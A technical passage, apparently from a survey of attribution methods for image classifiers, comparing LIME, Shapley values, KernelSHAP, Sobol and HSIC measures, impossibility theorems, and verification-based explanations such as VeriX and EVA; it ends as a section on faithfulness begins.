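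LIME's weights are meant to make the explanation local, meaning accurate for images close to the original. In Garreau and Mardaoui's tests, photographs had about 60 superpixels on average. A random mask removes about 30 of these, and even the least altered of 1,000 images is typically missing about 18. An image missing 30% of its superpixels gets a weight of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for one missing half, but weighting can't make up for nearby images that LIME never sampled. Default LIME therefore mostly describes how the network responds to photographs with about half of their content removed.

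The proof is also little help in judging whether 1,000 images are enough. The number of images it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default bandwidth. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when the bandwidth is small or there are many superpixels. In practice, comparing several runs is more informative.

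### LIME on models with known answers

Garreau and Mardaoui checked the limit on a simple detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel correctly scores 1 and the others 0. If it crosses p superpixels, each scores about 1/2^(p−1) when the bandwidth is large. Five runs of the software on a handwritten digit matched these predictions.

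They describe this as dividing the importance evenly, but the total also shrinks. Four superpixels score 1/8 each, for a total of only 1/2. Moving a superpixel boundary by one pixel can also halve a score if a sliver of the shape then falls in a second superpixel, even though the network has not changed.

For a linear model with weight w(u) at pixel u, the coefficient is

β_j = Σ w(u) · (x(u) − r(u))

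where the sum runs over the pixels in superpixel j, x is the image and r is the fill. This reveals a problem with the default fill. Superpixels group pixels of similar colour, so replacing one with its average colour may change very little. A plain red superpixel gets a score of 0 however strongly the model depends on red.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) adds that LIME coefficients can't serve as explanations if the linear fit approximates the network poorly. A simple check is the share of the response's variance that the fit explains. Under equal weights, this share is two thirds for both bird rules. For the shape detector it is p / (2^p − 1), where p is the number of superpixels the shape crosses, or only 27% for four superpixels. Anyone who publishes a LIME map should report this share, which requires no extra runs of the network.

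### The link to integrated gradients

A smooth network may behave roughly like a linear model near any one image, so Garreau and Mardaoui tested whether the linear formula also predicts LIME's results for real networks. They replaced the linear model's fixed weights with the gradient averaged along the path from the fill to the image, so the prediction for a superpixel is the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients.

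The comparison used the five highest-scoring superpixels from each method on 1,000 images per network. Overlap is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one, and lists chosen at random would score about 0.05.

| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 |
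| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 88 | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 121 | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 159 | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share roughly half their entries, between two and three out of five. This is far above chance, but too low to treat the methods as interchangeable on large networks. Garreau and Mardaoui also found that the scores themselves were quite different. The link disappears for models such as random forests, whose output changes in steps, because their gradient is zero everywhere.

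### The Shapley value

LIME's limit follows from how its software draws and weights images, while the Shapley value starts from the properties that a division of credit should have. It treats the regions as players who join a game one at a time. Each region's score is the change in the response when that region becomes visible, averaged over every possible order of revealing the regions.

For the bird photograph with a response of 0.9 if the head (A) or the wing (B) is visible and 0.1 otherwise, the six orders give:

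| Order | A | B | C (sky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the response for the full image minus the response with everything removed. Here, 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9 − 0.1.
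- Symmetry: two regions that always have the same effect get the same score.
- Dummy: a region that never changes the response gets 0.
- Additivity: if the response is the sum of two other responses, each region's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which breaks any response into simple games, each of which is nonzero only when every region in a certain group is visible. Symmetry, dummy and completeness require each game's value to be split equally among the regions in its group, and additivity combines the results. For example, the bird's response is 0.1, plus 0.8 if A is visible, plus 0.8 if B is visible, minus 0.8 if both are. A's score is therefore 0.8 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.4.

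### KernelSHAP

Computing the Shapley value exactly requires the response for all 2ᵈ selections of d regions. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP (2017) estimates it with a linear regression like LIME's but with different weights. A mask that keeps k of the d regions gets the weight

π = (d − 1) / ( C(d, k) · k · (d − k) )

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k regions. The formula gives an infinite weight to the full image and to the image with everything removed, so the fit must match the response exactly in both cases. That requirement enforces completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all possible masks with these weights, and without a penalty on large coefficients, gives the Shapley values exactly.

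The weights are largest for masks that keep almost nothing or almost everything. With 60 regions, the masks that keep exactly one region have about 15 times the total weight of those that keep 30, whereas most of the masks that LIME draws by default keep close to 30.

The shape detector shows how much this can matter. If the shape crosses p superpixels, each one scores as follows:

| Superpixels crossed | LIME, equal weights | KernelSHAP |
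|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The methods agree on the bird because only two of its regions affect the response. With ten superpixels, LIME's scores fall almost to zero, while KernelSHAP's still add up to 1. LIME with equal weights estimates the Banzhaf value from game theory, which is a region's average effect over all selections of the other regions, weighted equally. LIME's limit therefore has a theoretical basis too, but it doesn't satisfy completeness.

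### From the axioms to importance

Uniqueness is the main argument for Shapley values, but it does not establish that a region's Shapley value is its importance. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. Every selection of visible regions has a well-defined response.
2. A good division of the response satisfies the four axioms.
3. A region's share in that division is its importance for the user's question.

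The theorem shows only that, given a response for every selection, the axioms determine the division.

The response to a partly hidden image depends on the removal rule, which the axioms do not specify. In the photograph of a train on rails, the network does not use the rails. Their Shapley value is 0 under marginal removal but 0.16 under conditional removal, and both results satisfy all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey report that Sundararajan and Najmi identified at least four such "Shapley values" and showed that they disagree even on simple examples.

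Researchers also disagree about which rule is correct. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend marginal removal for almost all purposes.

The axioms do not determine the regions either. Suppose the segmentation splits the bird's wing into two superpixels, and either one is enough for the label. Three regions can now each produce the full response alone, so each scores 0.27. Splitting the wing has therefore lowered the head's score from 0.4 to 0.27.

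Completeness and additivity are also easier to defend for dividing money than for explaining a model. Partners who divide a profit have to pay out all of it, but an explanation can leave part of a response unassigned if that part depends on several regions jointly. Additivity is reasonable when a model adds up separate outputs, but in the bird example additivity combines games that the network never computes.

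The weakest step is treating a fair share as a measure of importance. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values do not automatically suit the purposes for which people want explanations. One reason is that the Shapley values for the bird photograph are the same whether either part alone is enough or both are needed. Sarpong and Commey also cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the axioms do not guarantee a good selection when someone wants to keep only a few features.

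A region can also have a high Shapley value without containing any evidence for the class. Suppose an X-ray classifier uses a calibration strip at the edge of the image to correct for exposure. The strip contains no information about the disease, but the classifier needs it to interpret the rest of the scan. A high score for the strip would accurately show someone debugging the classifier what it relies on, but would mislead a doctor looking for signs of disease.

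The theorem is therefore good evidence for Shapley values once a user has fixed the removal rule and the regions and wants a division with these properties, but it does not show that the user should want such a division.

### Variance and dependence

Two other approaches borrow measures from statistics. Fel and colleagues (2021) applied Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the response, and Novello and colleagues (2022) applied a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. Both approaches use random masks and score each region by how the response varies with the part of the mask that covers it.

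Let z_j be the mask value of region j. Its first-order and total Sobol indices are

S_j = Var( E[f | z_j] ) / Var(f)

T_j = E[ Var( f | all mask values except z_j ) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index is the share of the variance that region j explains by itself. The total index also includes the region's interactions with other regions. If each mask value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the numerator of the first-order index is β_j² / 4, where β_j is LIME's coefficient for region j when all samples have equal weight. The first-order index therefore ranks regions by the absolute value of that coefficient.

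HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, compares pairs of random masks. A function k measures how similar the two masks are at region j, and a function l measures how similar the two responses are. The score is

HSIC = E[k · l] + E[k] · E[l] − 2 · E[ E′[k] · E′[l] ]

where E′ averages over the second mask while the first stays fixed. With suitable similarity functions, HSIC is zero only if the response is statistically independent of z_j. It can thus detect a region that changes the spread of the responses but not their average.

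The table compares the measures for region A under four rules, with mask values of 0 or 1.

| Rule | Shapley value | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if A or B is visible, otherwise 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Positive |
| 0.9 if A and B are both visible, otherwise 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Positive |
| 0.9 if exactly one of A and B is visible, otherwise 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
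| 0.5 if A is visible; otherwise 0.9 with B and 0.1 without | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Positive |

The total Sobol index detects A's influence under all four rules, including the two where the Shapley value is 0. That makes it the best of these measures for finding regions that a network uses only in combination. But no measure in the table distinguishes the first two rules. Sobol indices and HSIC are also never negative, so they can't separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

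Estimating the total index takes many runs of the network. A standard method draws N masks, redraws the value of one region at a time, and averages the squared changes in the response. This requires N · (d + 1) runs, or 5,000 for 100 masks on a 7 by 7 grid. HSIC can reuse one set of masks for every region, so the number of runs does not have to grow with the grid in the same way.

With both methods, the user must choose the fill, the grid, the mask distribution and the number of masks. For HSIC, the user must also choose two similarity functions, k and l, and this choice can determine whether HSIC adds anything to LIME's coefficients. If k is 1 for equal mask values and 0 otherwise, and l is the product of the two responses, HSIC reduces to β_j² / 8 and again ranks regions by the size of LIME's coefficient.

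### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general limit on every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity is essentially the additivity axiom. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input.

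A model with one input feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature has the value 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output. Compare

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = 2x − 4 · max(0, x − 0.75)

Both models return 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But increasing the feature slightly raises the output of f₁ and lowers the output of f₂. Any rule that predicts the direction of this change from the score alone must treat the models alike. If it predicts an increase with probability q, it is right with probability q for f₁ and 1 − q for f₂, which is no better than flipping a biased coin. Adding more features doesn't help, because in a model that sums a separate function of each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score every function separately.

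The result is a worst case and does not show that the scores are uninformative for every network. For a linear model with a known input and baseline, a feature's score shows the direction of its effect. But a user who has only the scores cannot tell whether the network resembles f₁ or f₂ near the input. Sarpong and Commey overstate the theorem when they write in their introduction that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem covers only complete and linear methods and what people can infer from their scores.

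Plain gradients, occlusion, RISE and LIME with its usual weights are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. The gradient gives the correct answer to the question about f₁ and f₂ because it measures the effect of a very small change. LIME and occlusion, however, run the network only on images in which each region is either fully visible or replaced, so they produce identical maps for two networks that agree on those images, no matter how differently the networks respond to a slightly brighter pixel.

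Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define a concrete question and test it directly by running the model repeatedly. Here, two runs are enough, one with the feature at 1 and one at 1.01. A question about a range of changes needs more runs, chosen to cover that range. The advice is also sound for image classifiers. Someone who wants to know whether a model would assign the same label without the snow should remove the snow in several realistic ways and check whether the label changes, instead of trying to infer the answer from a Shapley value.

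### Other impossibility results

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for individual features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. The shape detector illustrates a similar problem. If the shape crosses ten superpixels, each has a Shapley value of 0.1, but removing any one of them lowers the response by 1. Scoring the ten as a single group gives 1, which matches the drop.

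The paper proves a positive result for grouped scores and criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear way forward. That criticism seems unfair, since direct testing is a way forward. Grouping is still useful, but it needs a method for choosing the groups. *Sum-of-Parts* trains networks that learn their own groups, so it cannot explain a network already trained another way.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings that should hold across several models. Suppose trains and rails always appear together in the training photographs, and one of two equally accurate networks relies on the train while the other relies on the rails. A ranking faithful to both would have to put each region above the other. Using one ranking for both networks would be unfaithful to one of them, and a tie would leave the pair unordered. The preprint proves that no ranking can be faithful,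 stable and complete in such cases. "Complete" here seems to mean that the ranking orders every pair, not that the scores add up to the response.

The proof is four lines long, and the preprint includes a version checked by Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the data from one trained network. A faithful explanation of a particular network is still possible, because that explanation need not remain true after retraining.

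### A reporting checklist

A published map should at least state the many choices its scores depend on. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. The table applies it to a hypothetical RISE map.

| Item | What to report | Example for a RISE map |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | VGG16 trained on ImageNet; probability of "goldfish" |
| R2 | Features and display | Scores for pixels; colours stretched from lowest to highest |
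| R3 | Baseline | Zero at the network's input |
| R4 | Removal rule or mask distribution | 7 by 7 grid, each cell kept with probability one half |
| R5 | Sampling strategy | Independent random masks, enlarged and shifted |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied or not | Not complete; irrelevant pixels get the average response |
| R7 | Samples, seeds and error | 4,000 masks, the seed, and the standard error from ten batches |
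| R8 | Sanity checks | Similarity to the map after randomising the weights |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Deletion and insertion scores; spread across seeds |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Masked images unlike the training data |

Most of these items take one line, and several would have prevented problems described earlier. With R3 and R4, readers of the flood maps would know which fill produced them, and with R7 they would know when two regions differ by less than the sampling error. However, disclosing a choice does not justify it, and a map with an unsuitable fill can satisfy the whole checklist if its author names the fill.

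Sarpong and Commey also suggest that, when two methods disagree, researchers check that both explain the same output and use the same features, compare their removal rules and baselines, and estimate the sampling error of each with a larger budget. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

None of the checklist's ten items requires authors to state the question that the map should answer. An eleventh could require them to state it and report the result of testing it directly on the network.

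## Regions with a guarantee

Most of the methods so far test a region with one or a few fills, and the result may not hold for other fills. Some researchers have therefore tried to make claims about a region that hold for a whole set of fills. They use tools from information theory and from formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of programs.

### Every filling, most fillings and a limit in bits

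Let S be the inputs that stay fixed while the others may change. A guarantee about S can take several forms:

- Every filling: the prediction stays the same whatever values the other inputs take. Such a set is called a sufficient reason.
- Most fillings: if the other inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution, the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ. Such a set is δ-relevant.
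- Limited information: the prediction survives when noise hides the other inputs so well that at most a stated number of bits about them gets through.

A classifier with three binary inputs shows the difference. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) uses it to illustrate how a neural network can compute a logical rule. The classifier returns 1 if x₃ is 0 or if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1) it returns 1.

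| Inputs kept | Output with zeros elsewhere | Fillings that give 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| x₁ | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| x₃ | 0 | 1 of 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 1 of 2 |

If zero is the only fill, the preservation game keeps no features, because the classifier also returns 1 for (0, 0, 0). Guaranteeing that output for 70% of fillings requires keeping either x₁ or x₂, and guaranteeing it for every filling requires keeping both. Keeping x₃ as well as x₁ lowers the share of fillings for which the classifier returns 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. Keeping more of the input can therefore weaken a probabilistic guarantee, but never one that covers every filling.

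The limit can be seen in bits with the input (1, 1, 0), if each value is normally a fair coin flip and so carries one bit. If a fresh coin flip replaces x₃, the output stays 1, so the classifier needs no information about x₃. But the output also stays 1 if fresh flips replace x₁ and x₂ instead. A value can therefore get zero bits even if the classifier uses it, as long as the values it still receives are enough to determine the output. Noise can also hide a value partially. For example, a copy of x₃ that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits about x₃.

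The input (1, 1, 0) has two minimal sufficient reasons, x₃ alone and x₁ with x₂. Inputs with more features can have far more. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons for one handwritten digit, some of them very different from each other.

### Rate-distortion explanations

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, look for the smallest set that keeps the response nearly constant when everything else is random. Let y be an image that equals x on S and contains random noise elsewhere. The distortion of S, and the smallest set that keeps it below ε, are

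D(S) = E[ ½ · (f(x) − f(y))² ]

R(ε) = min { |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }

The terms come from data compression, where the rate is the amount of data kept and the distortion is the error after reconstruction. If the output is always 0 or 1, a set is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. In the table, keeping x₁ gives a distortion of 1/8.

The noise follows a normal distribution whose mean and variance match the training images. One version treats pixels as independent, and another includes the 30 strongest patterns of correlation between them.

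There are far too many sets to try, so Macdonald and colleagues let each pixel have a mask value s between 0 and 1. They then minimise D(s) + λ · Σ s by gradient descent. The average over the noise is also expensive, but it splits into two simpler parts:

D = ½ · (f(x) − E[f(y)])² + ½ · Var(f(y))

The method needs only the mean and variance of the output, which it estimates layer by layer. It treats the values entering a layer as normally distributed, calculates their mean and variance after the layer, and treats the result as normal again. For example, the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. Half of the outputs are exactly zero, so their distribution is not normal, but the next layer's calculation assumes that it is.

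These shortcuts make the problem manageable but remove the guarantee, because the computed distortion is approximate and the search may miss the smallest set. The weight λ also brings back the trade-off that Fong and colleagues criticised. Macdonald and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for digits and 0.05 for photographs, after tuning on one image from each dataset. *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version that instead fixes the number of inputs kept, much as extremal perturbations fix the area.

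The tests used a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and a VGG16 retrained on small colour photographs. Starting from noise, Macdonald and colleagues restored the pixels in order of relevance and tracked the distortion on 50 images per dataset. With their method, the distortion fell fastest on digits, and on photographs it fell fastest while few pixels were visible, but not throughout. The test favours their method because it measures the quantity the method minimises, with the same kind of noise. Macdonald and colleagues give no run times. Their method produces a graded map rather than a region of definite size.

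*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to any differentiable model, with examples from audio and simulations of cities. CartoonX applies the same idea to wavelet coefficients.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, for ½ ≤ δ < 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete, which makes it extremely hard. The "NP" part reflects the number of candidate sets, and the "PP" part reflects the need to count successful fillings for each one.

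Even an approximately smallest set is hard to find in the worst case. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. For an image with d = 50,176 pixels and α = 0.1, that factor is about 17,000, compared with at most 50,176 for keeping the entire image.

The proof starts from a standard hard problem: can any assignment of true and false make a given logical formula true? It turns the formula into a classifier as follows:

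1. Make many copies of each variable, and treat the variable as true only if all its copies are 1.
2. Add a long list of extra inputs. The classifier returns 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra inputs are 1.
3. Ask for an explanation of the input in which everything is 1.

If some assignment makes the formula true, fixing the copies of the variables that are true in that assignment is enough. The other variables are almost certainly false, because their many random copies are rarely all 1. If no assignment works, only the extra inputs can produce a 1, and nearly all of them must stay fixed. An algorithm that could reliably tell these cases apart would solve the original problem.

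ReLU networks can compute any such rule, so the result applies to them too. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends it to decision trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result, and that people often solve such problems well in practice. Checking a given region is also much easier than finding the smallest one. Suppose a user wants to distinguish a region that works for at least 90% of fillings from one that works for less than 80%. By the researchers' sampling bound, about 920 random fillings are enough to keep the chance of error below 1%, regardless of the network's size. The fillings must be new, because a region may work unusually well on the fillings used to find it. This check can give a region from any method a probabilistic guarantee, but it can't show that no smaller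 region would work.

### Information bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add the noise inside the network instead of to the image. Let R be a value in an inner layer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ across images. A mask value m between 0 and 1 mixes it with normal noise of the same mean and spread:

Z = m · R + (1 − m) · noise

The search minimises the classification error plus β times the information that gets through. With r = (R − μ)/σ, the information measure for one value is

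−log₂(1 − m) + ((1 − m)² + m²r² − 1) / (2 ln 2) bits

For r = 1, this is 0 bits at m = 0, 0.64 bits at m = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at m = 0.9. Adding up the channels at each position gives a map in bits. The formula treats the values in the layer as independent and normal, which makes the result an upper bound on the information, but only on average over images. The map for one photograph shows that photograph's contribution to the average.

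A score of zero means that noise has completely replaced the values at that position. If the network still predicts the right class, those values were not necessary for the prediction. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero. Schulz and colleagues say the tree's low score guarantees that it was unnecessary.

That claim is too strong. The scores are close to zero rather than exactly zero, so some information still gets through. The guarantee also covers positions in an inner layer, not the pixels underneath them. Each position depends on a patch of surrounding pixels, so neighbouring positions may carry information about the tree. Schulz and colleagues also note that the network may still use a zero-scored area when there is no noise.

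Each map takes ten steps with ten noisy copies at each step, for a total of 100 runs of the network. The table shows results for VGG16 and ResNet-50. The degradation score is the area between two response curves, one for removing the lowest-ranked tiles first and one for removing the highest-ranked first. The box score is the share of top-ranked pixels inside a box around the object. Higher scores are better on both measures.

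| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Occlusion, 14-pixel patches | 0.228 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.358 |

Schulz and colleagues chose their settings by searching for the best degradation score, so their small lead on that measure is weak evidence. Their lead on bounding boxes is much larger, but it shows agreement with human labels rather than with the network. The map also depends on β, and if β is large enough, noise removes everything and the map is uniform.

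### VeriX and proofs for individual pixels

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, prove that certain pixels are sufficient for a prediction, meaning that the prediction cannot change if those pixels stay fixed and every other pixel changes by at most ε. This guarantee covers every possible filling of the other pixels only when ε is 100%.

VeriX works through the pixels one at a time:

1. Rank the pixels by how much the response changes when each one is set to zero or inverted, and start with the least sensitive.
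2. Allow the next pixel to change, together with all the pixels already released. Ask a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks, whether any change of up to ε can alter the prediction.
3. If the verifier proves that none can, release the pixel. Otherwise keep it fixed and save the altered image that changed the prediction.
4. Continue until every pixel has been tested.

The order in which inputs are tested affects how many stay fixed. For the three-input classifier and the input (1, 1, 0), testing x₁ first, then x₂ and x₃, leaves only x₃ fixed, while the reverse order leaves x₁ and x₂ fixed. We can't drop an input from either set without losing the guarantee, yet the second set is twice as large as the first. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that this difference matters even for decision trees, where it is easy to find a set from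 which no input can be dropped but hard to find the smallest set.

The main results were as follows. Anchors is an earlier method that looks for superpixels that are almost sufficient.

| | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 |
| Permitted change ε | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pixels kept by VeriX | 181 | 357 |
| Pixels kept with a random order | 294 | 384 |
| Time per image, VeriX | 175 s | 854 s |
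| Pixels kept by Anchors | 495 | 558 |
| Time per image, Anchors | 13 s | 26 s |

On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.5% is about one step. For traffic signs, VeriX proves that the prediction stays the same if 357 pixels are fixed and the others change by about one step, which is a much smaller change than removing them. The region also depends on ε. For one handwritten zero, no pixel had to stay fixed when ε was 1%, but many did at larger values.

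Wu and colleagues also compared robustness. They pasted regions from Anchors onto 1,000 other images, and only 37 of 100 digit regions and 15 of 100 traffic-sign regions kept their prediction every time. The comparison is unfair to Anchors because the 100% they list for VeriX refers to changes of at most ε, and they did not paste the VeriX regions onto other images.

A similar problem affects their most practical example, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. They suggest that, with ε at 5%, modest changes in brightness due to weather would not affect the estimate much. But the proof assumes the selected pixels stay fixed, and a change in the weather would alter those pixels too.

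Large networks are the main obstacle. With ε at 3%, VeriX took 83 minutes per digit and 3.6 hours per traffic sign on a convolutional network. A faster verifier is sometimes inconclusive, and VeriX then keeps the pixel in the region. This preserves the proof but enlarges the region, from 181 to 331 pixels for the digits in the table. With this verifier, VeriX took 2.4 hours per image on a network with 106,416 ReLU units, while the first layer of ResNet-50 alone has 802,816.

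Later work has improved the search. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduces VeriX+ and reports that it is faster and finds smaller regions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first tries each proof on a simplified network, built so that a proof of sufficiency also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the method looks for a counterexample on the original network. If it finds one, it keeps the feature; otherwise, it makes the simplified network more detailed and tries again. The final region is the same one a direct search on the original network would find, so the simplification can save time but can't make the region smaller.

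### EVA and bounds on the output

*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses verification to score regions rather than select them. Its method, EVA, calculates a range for each class score that contains the score of every image within ε of the original. It does this layer by layer. For example, if a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b must be between 0.5 and 1.1.

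Such ranges are safe but often too wide. For example, if a lies in an interval of width 0.2, a calculation that treats the two terms of a − a separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always 0.

Let O be the highest possible score of any other class minus the lowest possible score of the predicted class, according to these ranges. If O is zero or negative, no image in the set can change the prediction to another class. The score of region u is

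EVA(u) = O(every pixel may change) − O(every pixel outside u may change)

The bound on the output is guaranteed, but the attribution score is not, because the score is the difference between two upper bounds. Suppose fixing a region lowers the true value from 2 to 1 but lowers the bound from 5 to 1.5. EVA then gives the region a score of 3.5 instead of 1. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks the pixels in the closest prediction-changing perturbation above all other pixels, but their proof uses the true values instead of the bounds.

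On handwritten digits, O averaged 4.58 with the simplest way of calculating ranges and 1.55 with the most precise. Both averages are well above zero, so the bounds could not usually rule out a change in prediction. The more precise ranges also raised the insertion score from 0.588 to 0.736, so the choice of verifier affects the quality of the map.

EVA is fast on small images. With each image divided into a 12 by 12 grid, it took 1.29 seconds to explain a batch of digits and 12.7 seconds for a batch from CIFAR-10. One table gives the batch size as 500 and another as 100, but either way each explanation took less than 0.13 seconds. For VGG16 on ImageNet, EVA took about 65 seconds per image. In that case it estimates the ranges at a late layer by sampling and verifies only the rest of the network, so the result is no longer guaranteed, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge.

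On CIFAR-10, a version that uses only sampling did better than the verified version on two of four measures and worse on the other two, but took 15 times as long. The clearest benefit of verification in these tests is therefore speed.

### Stability certificates

In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) consider what happens when more of the original image is revealed. If a dog's face is enough for the label "dog", revealing some of the background should not change the label. This kind of stability involves no new image content, but it still depends on what fills the hidden parts.

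Xue and colleagues prove that relaxed forms of stability hold if masking a feature can change the model's scores only slightly. Ordinary networks do not have this property, so they smooth the network by averaging its scores over random masks. Suppose each mask keeps a feature with probability p. Revealing one more feature then matters only in the share p of runs that keep it, so a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most p. If the top class leads by g, its lead survives the addition of r features whenever

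r < g / (2p)

With a lead of 0.6 and p = 0.25, the guarantee covers one extra feature. A lead cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee for ten features requires p below 0.05. The network would then receive less than 5% of the available features in each run, which is likely to hurt its accuracy. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) say in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that earlier certificates need heavy smoothing and are often conservative. Their alternative, soft stability, is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a limited number of randomly chosen features are revealed. They estimate it by sampling, which works for any model and any attribution method. By a standard statistical bound, 738 samples give an estimate within 0.05 of the true probability with 95% confidence. The number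 of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network, although each sample takes longer to evaluate on a larger one.

Mild smoothing has also been found to give a better balance between accuracy and stability. The size of the region comes from the user's chosen attribution method, not from either kind of certificate. Soft stability is easier to apply, but a value of 95% still allows one addition in twenty to change the label.

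### Unlikely images, chosen distributions and cost

Guarantees for every filling tend to require large regions because they must hold even for images that would never occur. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, each on or off, and a classifier returns 1 if at least 400 are on. If every pixel is on, a guarantee for every filling must keep 400 of them, in case all the others are off. If random fillings switch each pixel on with probability one half, a 99% guarantee doesn't need to keep any pixels, because about 500 will be on. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) also notes that allowing a small share of failures can make the required sets of features arbitrarily smaller.

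But this saving depends on the distribution. For the same classifier and image, the 99% guarantee needs about 350 pixels if the fillings switch each pixel on with probability one tenth. A probabilistic guarantee therefore means little unless the distribution is stated.

More realistic fillings don't always solve this. In the earlier example of a train on rails, conditional fillings usually put the train back, so keeping only the rails would preserve the label "train" for 90% of fillings, even though the network ignores the rails.

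Wu and colleagues limit the change to ε because they consider arbitrary fillings unnecessary and unrealistic. This makes sense if the concern is small disturbances, but most users of an attribution map want to know whether the rest of the image matters, and a proof about tiny changes cannot establish that.

For a network the size of ResNet-50, the practical option is to find a region with any of the faster methods and test it on several hundred new fillings. The published result should include the distribution, the success rate and the number of fillings tested. Full proofs are better suited to small networks in safety-critical equipment, where a single missed case could be serious and a few hours of computation per image is acceptable.

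## Testing whether a highlighted region is the one the network uses

A user can check whether one region is sufficient by running the network on several hundred new fillings. To choose between attribution methods, researchers need to grade whole maps, and they disagree about how. The usual tests have different flaws, which favour different methods.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

A map is faithful if it reflects what the network uses. It is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, and useful if people who see it get better at some task, such as predicting when the network will be wrong.

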